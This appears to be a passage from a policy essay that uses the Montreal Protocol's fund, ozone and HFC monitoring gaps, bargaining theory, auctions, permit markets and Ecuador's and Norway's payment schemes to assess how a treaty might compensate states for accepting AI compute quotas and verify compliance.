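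These HFC figures provide a crude test of the fund's effect. Of the 14 countries above their baselines, eight, or 57 percent, already had an approved plan for cutting HFCs with the fund's money. Among all 122 countries, the share was about 60 percent, assuming that the group included all 73 countries with approved plans. If the plans were already keeping countries within their limits, countries with plans should have made up a much smaller share of those above their baselines. But most of the plans were new and little of the money had reached factories, so the comparison is better evidence that the fund is slow than that it is ineffective.

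A country can also comply without reducing anything. Botswana's plan commits it to bringing HFC use to 15 percent below its baseline by 2029, but the baseline is so generous that this target is more than double the country's average use in 2020–2022. If a compute fund used generous growth baselines, every recipient could comply fully while buying more chips.

### How much the money caused

The best evidence for the fund is its role in getting China and India to join the treaty. Tieszen (2010), in *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund*, a master's report in economics, says the two countries made ratification conditional on raising the fund's first budget from $160 million to $240 million. Early estimates of the aid they would need were $1.4 billion for China and almost $2 billion for India. Tieszen also cites a 2003 study by Zhao and Ortolano, who called the fund China's "dominant incentive"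 for ratifying, though not its only one. By July 2009, China had received $851 million, a third of all the money the fund had paid out.

A government that expects to be paid has an incentive to say it won't join without the money, so its demands don't prove that it would have stayed out. China had other reasons to join. The treaty restricts trade between members and non-members in the controlled chemicals and products that contain them, such as refrigerators. Tieszen notes that outside the treaty, China could not have exported such goods to members, and that its leaders already wanted more efficient, modern factories.

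In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett gives these trade restrictions much of the credit for holding the treaty together. Each country that joins leaves those still outside with one fewer trading partner, which makes staying out more costly. Barrett also thinks the payments mattered, because they made joining worthwhile for poorer countries and made it fairer to threaten those countries with sanctions.

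If compliance required both payment and trade restrictions, there may be no sensible way to divide the credit between them. For example, a hypothetical country might lose 10 by complying and 6 by being shut out of trade, and could get 5 from the fund. Neither the payment nor the threat of lost trade would be enough on its own to outweigh the loss from complying, but together they would total 11.

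| What the treaty includes | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out | What the country does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade restrictions only | 10 | 6 | Stays out |
| Payment only | 5 | 0 | Stays out |
| Both | 5 | 6 | Joins |
| Trade restrictions only, after substitutes get cheaper | 4 | 6 | Joins |

In the third row, the country joins only if there are both payments and restrictions, so supporters of either could attribute its joining entirely to the measure they favor. In the fourth row, substitutes are cheap enough for the country to join without payment. China and India probably started in the first row and later moved some way towards the fourth as companies developed replacements for more uses.

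Most of these studies examine why countries joined rather than why they complied. Elizabeth DeSombre and Joanne Kauffman made this distinction in their 1996 study of the fund's early years, calling the fund a "partial success story". They credited it with helping to bring large developing countries into the treaty, but it was slower to pay for actual reductions.

Statistical evidence is thin, and some of it suggests that rich countries, at least, needed little persuading. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) analysed the cuts that 61 countries made in CFC emissions in the late 1980s and found a pattern consistent with countries acting in their own interest. They suggested that the treaty partly formalised cuts countries were already willing to make. The study covers the years before the fund existed, so it can't show what the fund achieved, but it is a reason not to credit a treaty with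 every reduction that follows it.

The fund's effect on compliance is hard to measure by comparing countries that received money with similar ones that didn't, because almost every developing country received some. The few that received none tended to be richer, like South Korea, and might have found it easier to comply anyway.

Official evaluations don't solve this problem. MOPAN, a network of 19 mostly donor countries, assessed the fund in *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020), reviewing 64 documents, interviewing staff of the fund and its agencies, and surveying partners from 26 countries. It concluded that the fund had contributed significantly to the phase-out and was "extremely successful" in supporting compliance, and it praised the fund's independent checks before each tranche. But it didn't estimate what would have happened without the money.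 It also found that the fund's own evaluations were not challenging or analytical enough and tended to report results without explaining them.

Two plants where the fund pays for HFC-23 destruction give a clearer before-and-after comparison. Mexico and Argentina together reported emissions of 162 tonnes of the gas in 2021. In 2024, Argentina reported none and Mexico reported 400 grams. The Kigali agreement already required these cuts, so the money may mainly have made them happen sooner. The figures also come from the two governments themselves. The Environmental Investigation Agency was surprised by reports of zero emissions, because recent studies have found that even plants with the best equipment release some gas.

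I think this evidence shows that the money was important in getting the largest developing countries to join and helped many others comply sooner. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that a state will keep any limit if other countries pay it enough.

### CFC-11 after the phase-out

China had closed its CFC plants with the fund's support, and developing countries were supposed to stop producing CFCs by 2010. But worldwide emissions of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, began to rise in 2013.

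Scientists found the increase by measuring the air at stations around the world, which showed that the total was too high. Two of the stations, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, were close enough to China to help locate the source. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that the concentration at these two stations jumped when polluted air passed overhead, and that the jumps got larger after 2012. Stations outside Asia recorded no such change. The researchers then used weather data to simulate where the polluted air had come from. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* names Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces as the source.

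*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) reports that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The additional emissions total about 28,000 tonnes over the four years. The measurements couldn't identify the factories or the industry responsible, although the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions earlier reports that Chinese foam makers were still using the gas.

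The source of the rest of the global increase remained unclear. The Conversation (2019) pointed to gaps in the networks that detect regional emissions, so similar emissions in a region without nearby stations might have been much harder to locate.

The international response was mild. At a meeting in Quito in November 2018, the parties promised to share what they knew about illegal production and use of CFC-11, according to Battesti (2018). China closed some illegal plants. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) found that eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year by 2019, below the 7,200 tonnes a year before the increase. Exposure and Chinese policing seem to have reduced emissions even though no tranche of funding depended on the result.

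China's HCFC agreement ran from 2011 to 2015, so the fund was paying China while CFC-11 emissions were rising. The payments gave the fund no automatic leverage over those emissions, because the agreement's conditions covered only HCFCs and its checks relied on official records. The Chinese government may well have met every condition in good faith while unlicensed companies produced CFC-11. A compute fund could face the same problem, because a state could keep its declared data centres within the quota while a company inside its borders trained models elsewhere.

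### Two gaps that remain open

The Environmental Investigation Agency also found that developing countries' reported HCFC production exceeded their reported use every year from 2014 to 2024. The surplus totals 19,976 ODP tonnes, enough to supply these countries for 1.7 years at the 2025 limit. Some of it could be in storage, some could have gone to richer countries, and some could have been imported without being recorded. Because the totals don't show whether the surplus was stockpiled or smuggled, they justify an investigation but don't prove a breach.

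The gap is much larger for HFC-23, the waste gas whose carbon credits once earned refrigerant makers more than their refrigerant did. In September 2026 the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) compared countries' reports with atmospheric measurements.

| HFC-23 | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Generated as waste in 2024, before any destruction | 23,809 |
| Emissions that governments reported from HCFC and HFC plants in 2024 | 1,003 |
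| Panel's estimate for other known sources | 500–2,500 |
| Emissions calculated from the atmosphere, 2022–2024 | 14,000 ± 1,000 |

Reported emissions are only 4 percent of the waste gas. For the atmospheric figure to be right, about half of the gas would have to be escaping, or factories would have to be generating much more of it than governments report. The panel could not explain a difference of about 10,000 tonnes. It found no other known source large enough, concluded that measurement uncertainties were too small to account for the difference, and questioned whether governments' reports were complete.

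China reported 938 of the 1,003 tonnes. McKenna and Pike (2025) describe a study that traced 40 percent of global emissions to eastern China alone. Of a 14,000-tonne total, that would be 5,600 tonnes, about six times what the whole country reported. India reported zero emissions from five plants in 2023. Countries also estimate their emissions using different methods, which they don't describe in enough detail to compare.

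In November 2026 the parties encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties could not agree on how to run additional monitoring stations, or on measures to improve licensing and combat illegal trade. The fund has made a small start by deciding in July to pilot projects that improve atmospheric monitoring, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

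The parties have good evidence that something is wrong, but they have not established who is responsible for most of the missing HFC-23. They can hardly deduct $160 per kilogram for gas they can't assign to a country.

### Looking for chips instead of gas

Air sampling can't show whether a state is training a forbidden model. The nearest equivalent is to count the chips the world's factories have made and compare that total with the number whose owners are known. Epoch AI couldn't trace 4.5 million chips, 22 percent of the total, to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of these to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect further tracing to leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

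That gap is already proportionally smaller than the one for HFC-23, but it shows only that hidden computing capacity could exist. A missing chip might be in a forbidden cluster, a university laboratory or a landfill, whereas a station detects CFC-11 only if somebody has released it.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, ensuring that new chips are monitored, and finding chips that are already hidden. They consider the first two manageable. Inspectors can cut the power to a whole building if they can't verify what its chips are being used for. A treaty could also track every new advanced chip from the factory, or stop production altogether, because so few companies make them.

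The third task gets harder as clusters get smaller. One satellite-image classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample, but missed all four below that size. A cluster of 1,000 H100s doesn't need the large cooling equipment that reveals a cluster of 10,000. It can use air-cooled equipment like that on hospitals and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. There may be between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state tries to hide its chips, even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 can't be ruled out, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

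One advantage of compute over gas is that inspectors who find a warehouse full of chips can tell from its location which country's quota it counts against. Atmospheric measurements give only a total, which takes a weather model to trace to individual countries.

### How quickly a breach does its damage

Six years passed between the rise in CFC-11 emissions and the study that traced it to eastern China. The delay was tolerable because a few years of extra emissions slow the ozone layer's recovery without undoing it. The gas also stayed in the air, so scientists could still measure what factories had released years earlier.

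A training run can finish in days. The table shows how long hidden clusters would take to reach the limits proposed in the draft AI treaties, assuming the same per-chip speed as earlier and all the chips training one model.

| Hidden cluster | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 116 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
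| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 28 hours | 116 days |

A cluster of 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, could exceed the strictest limit in little more than a day. Under the loosest limit, inspectors would have more than three years to find it. Enforcing the strictest limit therefore depends almost entirely on finding hidden clusters before anyone uses them. Better algorithms make this harder because a smaller, less visible cluster can produce the same model.

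The ozone fund's compliance checks are also far too slow for an agreement on AI compute. If China had exceeded its HCFC limit from January 2013, the Committee would first have checked that year's figures when it considered a tranche at the end of 2014, almost two years later. In Gan's model of a pause, the leading country needs to be able to respond within about seven months. A compute fund would need continuous monitoring, perhaps monthly tranches, and the power to suspend a payment before all the parties had met to discuss it.

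### What a withheld payment is worth

The simplest penalty to copy would be the one in China's agreement, set at twice the payment rate. If the fund paid $17,520 for each forgone accelerator-year, a state would lose $35,040 for each accelerator it secretly used for a year. A company that already owned the chips could rent each one out for $17,520 a year and spend about $1,150 running it, for a gain of about $16,370. The expected penalty would exceed that gain if the chance of being caught was above 47 percent and the government passed the penalty on to the company.

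A state that wants a lead in AI can be penalized by at most the money the fund hasn't yet paid it. In the running example, the state that would have doubled its compute every year claims $19.3 billion over three years, with the yearly claim rising from $1.8 billion in the first year to $12.3 billion in the third. The table assumes that the fund pays each year's claim at the end of that year, that inspectors have a 30 percent chance of catching a cheating state in time, and that a state they catch loses everything still unpaid.

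| When the state considers cheating | Money still unpaid | Largest gain that this would deter |
|---|---|---|
| Start of year 1 | $19.3 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Start of year 2 | $17.5 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Start of year 3 | $12.3 billion | $3.7 billion |
| After the last payment | Nothing | Nothing |

If the fund paid at the start of each year instead, it would have nothing left to withhold during the third year, when the state would be giving up the most. But if it paid late, the recipient would have to trust donors whose contributions might not arrive.

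Even the $19.3 billion loss in the top row is small next to what a state might hope to gain. The lower figure for the prize in the earlier example about military power was $500 billion, and an extra tenth of that is worth $50 billion. The loss would not outweigh that gain even if inspectors were certain to catch the state, unless they caught it before it had gained anything. By contrast, a company that went back to CFC-11 presumably wanted cheaper foam, and modest fines or a few police raids could make that unprofitable.

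Trade restrictions would carry over better than payments in one respect. Members could stop selling chips to a state that broke its quota, and with so few producers, the state would struggle to buy them elsewhere. This would be a serious threat to a country that imports all its chips and still wants to expand. It would be a weaker threat to China, which makes some of its own chips, and to any state that already had enough chips to train the model it wanted. The cheating state would keep its existing chips, and the other members could not build up more compute than it had unless they relaxed their own quotas.

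## Ways to set a payment without measuring the loss

A government that expects compensation for a compute quota gains by overstating its loss, and donors gain by understating what the quota is worth to them. Each side also knows its own figure better than anyone else does. A fund could therefore stop trying to measure the loss and let bargaining, an auction or a market set the price.

### Why good deals fail

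*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies a seller and a buyer bargaining over one object. Each knows how much they value the object themselves, but only the range and odds of the other's value. Ideally they would trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The paper proves that no bargaining procedure can guarantee this if both sides can walk away and no outsider contributes money.

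Suppose a state's loss from a quota could be anything from zero to $20 billion, with every figure equally likely, and the same goes for the quota's value to the donors. Both sides name a price at the same moment. If the donors' price is at least as high as the state's, the state signs and they split the difference. Neither side does best by being honest. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite take from earlier work by Chatterjee and Samuelson, scaled to these figures, they name:

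*state's demand = ⅔ × its loss + $5 billion*

*donors' offer = ⅔ × the quota's value to them + $1.67 billion*

Suppose a state would lose $9 billion under a quota and demands $11 billion to accept it. Donors who value the quota at $12 billion offer $9.67 billion, so the talks fail, although any price between $9 billion and $12 billion would have left both sides better off. If the donors valued the quota at $15 billion, they would offer $11.67 billion and the state would sign for about $11.3 billion.

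Under these rules the two sides agree only when the quota is worth at least $5 billion more to the donors than it costs the state. About 44 percent of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties still get about 84 percent of the possible gains. No other rules would do better on average. Getting the remaining deals through would take an outside subsidy of at least $3.3 billion, which is as much as the average gain from perfect bargaining.

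### How far the theorem applies to a treaty

The theorem applies only when the range of donors' possible gains overlaps the range of states' possible losses. If donors were sure to gain more than any state could lose, they could always offer enough to cover the largest plausible loss and still benefit. The ozone treaty was probably close to this, since the estimated benefits were more than a hundred times the costs. For compute, the overlap is large because governments disagree about both the danger and the profits.

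The proof also assumes that the sides are indifferent to risk. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade becomes possible if the sides dislike risk enough, or if the sums are large enough to change how much they value money. Both conditions seem plausible for a government that might fall behind in AI. The proof further assumes that one side's value reveals nothing about the other's. That is doubtful here, because both values depend on how powerful AI becomes, and a high demand from a well-informed state might suggest that AI will be more powerful than the other side expected.

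A treaty also covers more than one issue. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, give international agreements as an example of such bargaining and study two parties with two assets. An efficient deal can be possible if each party owns one asset and the pair is worth more together, but not if one party owns both. This gives some support to bargaining over chips and market access together, though the assets in their model change hands, whereas a quota takes compute out of use.

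Bargaining over a treaty is also harder because many countries benefit from a state's restraint whether or not they pay for it, so each donor has a reason to understate its gain. The theorem also assumes that both sides keep the deal, which raises the commitment problem again. Threatening to cut off a state's chip supply helps, because the state then has less to gain by abandoning the deal.

So the theorem doesn't rule out a compute treaty, but it suggests that some states whose restraint is worth buying will stay out because they asked for too high a payment.

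### Five ways to set the price

| Design | Who sets the price | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated rate per accelerator-year | A committee of donors and recipients | The state if the rate is too low, the donors if it is too high |
| Reverse auction | The states that bid | Mostly the donors |
| Tradable permits | Buyers and sellers of permits | Sellers if permits are plentiful, buyers if they are scarce |
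| Payment adjusted later | A formula agreed in advance | The donors, if AI turns out to be very valuable |
| Payment in kind | Nobody has to | The recipient, if the service is worse than promised |

A negotiated rate is the closest of these methods to the ozone fund's thresholds. Suppose three hypothetical states, P, Q and R, could each give up 100,000 accelerator-years a year. Their true losses are $6,000, $11,000 and $16,000 per accelerator-year, but only they know this. At a rate of $12,000, P and Q join and the fund pays $2.4 billion. To get R as well, the fund has to pay all three states $16,000, which doubles the total to $4.8 billion for 50% more compute.

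The committee can't know in advance which states would accept a given rate, so it could set a rate of $15,000 that costs $600 million more than a rate of $12,000 and attracts no additional states. A flat rate is also most attractive to the states with the lowest losses, which may include states that were never going to buy the chips and whose promises would therefore change little.

### An auction with three bidders

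In a reverse auction, the sellers bid and the lowest bids win. Suppose the fund wants 200,000 accelerator-years, so it needs two of the three states. All three submit sealed bids, and the fund pays both winners the amount of the losing bid.

| State | Bid per accelerator-year | Result | Payment | Gain after its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $6,000 | Accepts a quota | $1.6 billion | $1.0 billion |
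| Q | $11,000 | Accepts a quota | $1.6 billion | $0.5 billion |
| R | $16,000 | Stays out | Nothing | Nothing |

This rule gives each state a reason to bid its true loss. If P bid $15,000, it would still win and get $16,000. If it bid $17,000, it would lose the auction and miss a gain of $1 billion.

To get honest bids, the fund spends $3.2 billion on restraint that costs the two states $1.7 billion. If R had bid $50,000, perhaps as a favour to its neighbours, the bill would have been $10 billion. A maximum price of $12,000 would limit the bill to $2.4 billion and still secure P and Q, but Q would have dropped out if its loss had been $13,000.

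An auction also sets only the price, so the fund still has to check that the 200,000 accelerator-years would have existed without the payment. The safest rule is to accept bids only for chips that states already own and will switch off. This rule excludes future growth, which is most of what states give up under a quota.

The auction works only if the fund can turn a bidder down. Suppose R has the leading AI companies, and a freeze without R is worthless. The donors would pay up to $10 billion a year for a freeze that covers R and one of the others. P and Q still compete with each other, so the fund pays P the amount Q bid, $1.1 billion. R faces no competition and can ask for anything up to the remaining $8.9 billion, which is $89,000 per accelerator-year, more than five times its loss.

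If the freeze needs all three states, they no longer compete with one another. Their losses total $3.3 billion, well below the freeze's $10 billion value, but each state can threaten to block the deal. If each asks for half of the $10 billion, their demands total $15 billion. The fund could make it safe for states to report their losses honestly by paying each one $10 billion less the other two states' losses. P would get $7.3 billion, Q $7.8 billion and R $8.3 billion, for a total of $23.4 billion. This again requires the missing subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified, and with three indispensable states it is $13.4 billion, more than the freeze is worth.

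In practice, the United States is the indispensable state. Its biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). No auction could treat it as one bidder among several. An auction might still work among smaller states with similar amounts of compute, where no single state's participation is essential.

### Permits to use compute

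Under a permit system, a treaty would cap the world's compute and give each state permits, say one per accelerator-year. A state that used less than its share could sell its spare permits, and nobody would have to calculate its loss.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a scenario called Plan A as a recommendation rather than a forecast. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), countries in Plan A cap their production of robots and compute, auction permits, and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. The paper treats this as a tax on capital combined with a basic income. The tax is harder to evade because companies have to buy permits before they build. But the dividend goes to people whether or not their country has given up any compute. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a similar market to reward efficiency, which is even further from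 compensating states.

Under a system of tradable permits, states would argue over how the treaty allocates permits instead of over baselines, because the allocation determines how much each state receives or pays. Suppose the treaty issues 20 million permits a year in proportion to population, and they trade at $5,000 each. A state with 2 percent of the world's people gets 400,000 permits. If it has only 100,000 accelerators, it can sell the other 300,000 permits for $1.5 billion a year. The United States, with about 4 percent of the world's people and 72 percent of its AI compute, would have to buy about 13.6 million permits for $68 billion a year, and would surely refuse. If the treaty instead allocated permits according to existing chips, the United States would pay nothing and the smaller state would have no permits to sell.

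The price can also collapse. According to the World Economic Forum article on carbon markets, Europe issued too many permits at first and prices crashed, although emissions covered by the scheme have since fallen by roughly 47 percent. A state that had accepted a quota because it expected to sell permits would have borne that loss.

The article's own design applies to risky training runs and requires fewer permits per unit of compute from developers with better safeguards. This rewards safety but loosens the cap. If every developer halved its requirement, the same permits would cover twice the compute. The article also acknowledges that developers might split their work into pieces below the threshold.

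Permits are even riskier for military compute, because a state that sells them may be selling to its rival. Carbon permits don't have this problem, since a ton of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it. The treaty could ban sales to rivals, but the permit market would then lose its largest buyers.

### Paying later, or in kind

In the earlier example of option value, a cluster that cost 100 would yield 300 if AI boomed, and the two sides could not settle how likely a boom was. The fund could avoid this argument by promising to pay the state 200 if AI boomed and nothing otherwise. A claimant who thinks a boom is likely would value this promise highly, and a donor who doubts it would expect to pay little, so both could sign without agreeing on the odds.

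However, the payment could be very large. The doubling state's missing accelerators would cost about $39 billion, and in the good case it would be owed $78 billion. If the donors had kept building, the same boom would have made them richer, but it would also have made them much stronger than the state they owed, and they might decide not to pay.

Somebody would also have to observe the gains. If the donors kept building, the evidence would come from their own economies and statisticians. If everyone stopped building, nobody would find out what the forgone clusters would have earned. A formula tied to chip rents would be easier to check, but rents can rise while the companies using the chips lose money.

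Payment in kind replaces the lost service instead of valuing it. Sastry and colleagues write that governments could use control over compute to spread AI development across countries or to pursue a joint AI megaproject. A treaty could promise a state time on monitored clusters abroad. In the earlier example, local customers rented 20,000 accelerators from an American company. At an estimated $14,710 each per year, replacing those would cost donors $294 million a year. The donors would not need to know what the service was worth to each customer. A hospital that would have paid $5 an hour for an accelerator would get one that costs the donors about $1.68 an hour.

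This would work well for hospitals and universities but badly for armies. A donor could cut off access during a dispute and might be able to see how the state was using the machines, so no army would accept this access as a replacement for its own chips. Under a worldwide cap, donors would also have to take the 20,000 accelerators from their own users.

### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

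In 2007 President Rafael Correa of Ecuador asked the world to pay his country to leave 846 million barrels of oil, a fifth of its reserves, under Yasuní National Park in the Amazon. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Yasuni-ITT Initiative in Ecuador* (2013), Ecuador valued the lost revenue at $7.2 billion and asked for half, $3.6 billion over 13 years. The other half was to be its own contribution.

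Oil has a public market price, which made the forgone revenue far easier to estimate than any loss from forgoing compute, but the estimate still went out of date. By the time the UN was raising money, its development agency, UNDP, put the forgone revenue at more than $10 billion, yet the request was still $3.6 billion. Basing the request on the value of the forest above the oil would have given a very different price. A 2007 study valued the forest's benefits to people, such as carbon storage and water regulation, at $14–38 billion with future benefits discounted by 3 percent a year, and at $204–750 billion with no discounting.

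Donors who gave at least $50,000 received a certificate for the same amount, which Ecuador would have to redeem, without interest, if it drilled. But even if donors had paid the full $3.6 billion, Ecuador could have refunded them and sold oil worth $10 billion. Before extraction costs, that would have left it $6.4 billion better off than keeping their money. A compute fund with only a refund clause would have the same weakness whenever AI became more valuable than the parties had expected.

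The offer never got far enough to test this. Ecuador had set a minimum of $100 million by the end of 2011, and it went ahead in January 2012 based on $116 million in pledges. Much of the support was verbal. The German parliament backed the plan unanimously, but the development minister, Dirk Niebel, refused to contribute because he didn't want to set a precedent of paying countries for not doing things. On 16 August 2013, the UN trust fund had commitments of $52.2 million and deposits of $10.2 million. Italy had promised $44.1 million and deposited $3.9 million.

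Correa had cancelled the plan the day before, saying the world had failed Ecuador. His fundraising team had spent $7.3 million. *Ecuador Yasuni Capital Window*, UNDP's accounts for the trust fund through 2014, records $10.6 million in contributions, $8.6 million in refunds, and no money transferred to projects.

Drilling in Ecuador's ITT oil field began in 2016. In 2023, 58.95 percent of voters chose to close the field, and a year later the government shut the first of the field's 247 wells, according to *Gobierno de Ecuador cierra el primer pozo petrolero* (Morales 2024). The closure has been slow. *Fuse Failure Shuts 161 Ecuador Oil Wells at Referendum-Hit ITT Block* (Silva 2026) reports that at least 161 wells were still running in September 2026, when a blown fuse stopped them and reduced output by about 25,000 barrels. Waorani people marched in Puyo to mark the vote's third anniversary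 and protest the delay, according to *Three Years After Ecuador's Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows* (Amazon Watch 2026).

Ecuador asked donors who had no obligation to pay for money in advance, in return for a promise with no end date. The ozone fund, by contrast, had a treaty, a scale of contributions and factories that could be inspected.

### Norway's payments for standing forest

Norway's forest payments raised far more, partly because Norway paid after the results were in. In 2008 it promised Brazil up to $1 billion by 2015 through the Amazon Fund, which Brazil's development bank manages. The bank calculated how much the fund could raise in roughly this way:

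*ceiling = (baseline clearing − actual clearing) × carbon dioxide per hectare × $5 per tonne*

The initial baseline was the average area cleared each year from 1996 to 2005, about 19,500 square kilometres. The bank updated it every five years. The $5 was a convention and didn't measure what ranchers or soy farmers would have earned from the land. For comparison, Ecuador's request came to almost $9 a tonne for the 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide it offered to keep in the ground.

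In the year to July 2009, Brazil cleared about 750,000 hectares, which was 1.2 million hectares less than the baseline. At 367 tonnes per hectare, the ceiling for that one year was about $2.2 billion, more than twice Norway's pledge for the whole period. So Norway mostly decided for itself how much to spend, and the formula showed that Brazil had done more than enough to earn it. By 2018 Norway had given about $1.2 billion.

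The money's effect is harder to judge. Clearing had already fallen by more than half between 2004 and 2008, before the first payment, as Brazil increased policing and created new reserves. In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro's government dissolved the committees that ran the fund, and Norway stopped paying. Clearing rose to about 13,000 square kilometres in 2021, so losing the money evidently did little to deter it. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva revived the fund in 2023, and by 2024 clearing had dropped by almost half from its 2022 level. Each of these shifts followed a change in Brazil's own policy. Because Norway paid after the fact, it did avoid paying for forest that Brazil cleared.

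Guyana's case is closer to that of a state that has not yet bought the compute it would forgo. Guyana had cleared very little forest, so it would have earned almost nothing against a baseline of past clearing. In 2009 Norway promised it up to $250 million, and the two governments later agreed on a baseline of 0.275 percent of the forest cleared a year. That was halfway between Guyana's own recent rate of 0.03 percent and an average of 0.52 percent for developing countries. Over the next few years Guyana's rate rose to between 0.05 and 0.08 percent, and it still earned most of the money.

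A critic could call that paying a country to clear more forest. Guyana could answer that its neighbours had cleared far more and that it had turned down the same opportunity. The agreement partly addressed this objection by reducing payments once clearing passed 0.056 percent and stopping them at 0.1 percent. A compute fund could likewise use a generous growth assumption to calculate the payment and a much tighter limit to decide whether the state gets it.

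### Paying only for costs an auditor can check

A narrower fund would pay only for documented costs, without pricing what a state might have gained. It would cover idled data centres, cancelled contracts, the conversion of buildings to other uses, and monitoring. Governments would bargain over lost growth and lost military options separately, as they do in other treaties.

The hypothetical state introduced at the start would have had 50,000 H100s and accepts a quota of 20,000. It owns 28,000, so it has to switch off 8,000. Suppose it has also ordered 10,000 more for $310 million and has to pay a fifth of that to cancel. The cancellation, conversion and monitoring costs are invented.

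| Cost over three years | Amount |
|---|---|
| Remaining value of 8,000 two-year-old chips | $124 million |
| Cancelling the order | $62 million |
| Converting the empty halls | $20 million |
| Meters and inspections for the other 20,000 chips | $30 million |
| Total | $236 million |

At $2 an hour, the same state could claim about $1.6 billion for its forgone compute, so this fund would pay 15 percent of that. The ozone fund's $695 million budget for 2027–2029 would cover almost three such states.

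The scheme's main advantage is that the fund can verify most of these costs. An inspector can count the 8,000 chips and an auditor can read the contract, so the state gains much less by exaggerating. The fund needs no growth forecast and doesn't reward a state for announcing projects. The two sides must still bargain over the remaining sums, which are uncertain, but they don't also have to argue about the invoices.

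The payments would also ease domestic politics. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats the United States as if a president could simply reorganise its data centres. Private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, and courts decide property claims. Other countries with private data centres would face some of the same obstacles. A government that could pay owners for idle chips and broken contracts would face fewer lawsuits and less opposition.

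Companies would try to inflate their claims, much as states could inflate a baseline. A company that expected a treaty could sign a contract with a friendly supplier and agree to a huge cancellation fee. The fund would need a cut-off date for contracts and a limit on fees.

A more serious objection is that the scheme pays least for forgoing expansion, the kind of restraint that matters most. The doubling state, which freezes at 100,000 accelerators, doesn't have to switch off any chips. If it had 30,000 on order at $31,000 each and paid the same one-fifth cancellation fee, it would get $186 million, about 1 percent of the $19.3 billion rental value of what it gives up. A state with modest plans might sign for that, but one that expected AI to transform its economy or protect it from a neighbour would not, and donors would have to offer it something else.

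Invoiced costs would have little bearing on whether the United States or China signed a deal. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would see any need for Plan A, since it trails the United States by perhaps eight months in AI but leads in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots. A reply defending the plan concedes that this would weaken China's motive, but points out that the country falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal. If China caught up, the United States might become the keener one. In either case, refunding cancelled orders wouldn't persuade the country that thinks it is winning, which has the least reason to sign.

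The critic also sees a gap in Plan A that this scheme would share. When the two governments disagree about a dangerous line of research, their presidents "bargain and threaten" until one gives way. The critic argues that an agreement should narrow what the parties can fight over, and that neither government would put its economy at the other's mercy without knowing how they would settle disputes. The reply is that even loosely structured bargaining would improve on the present. That may be true, but a third country would still have little idea what it could expect for its lost options. It would probably want those terms in writing before it switched off any chips, even if the fund had already agreed to pay for the chips.
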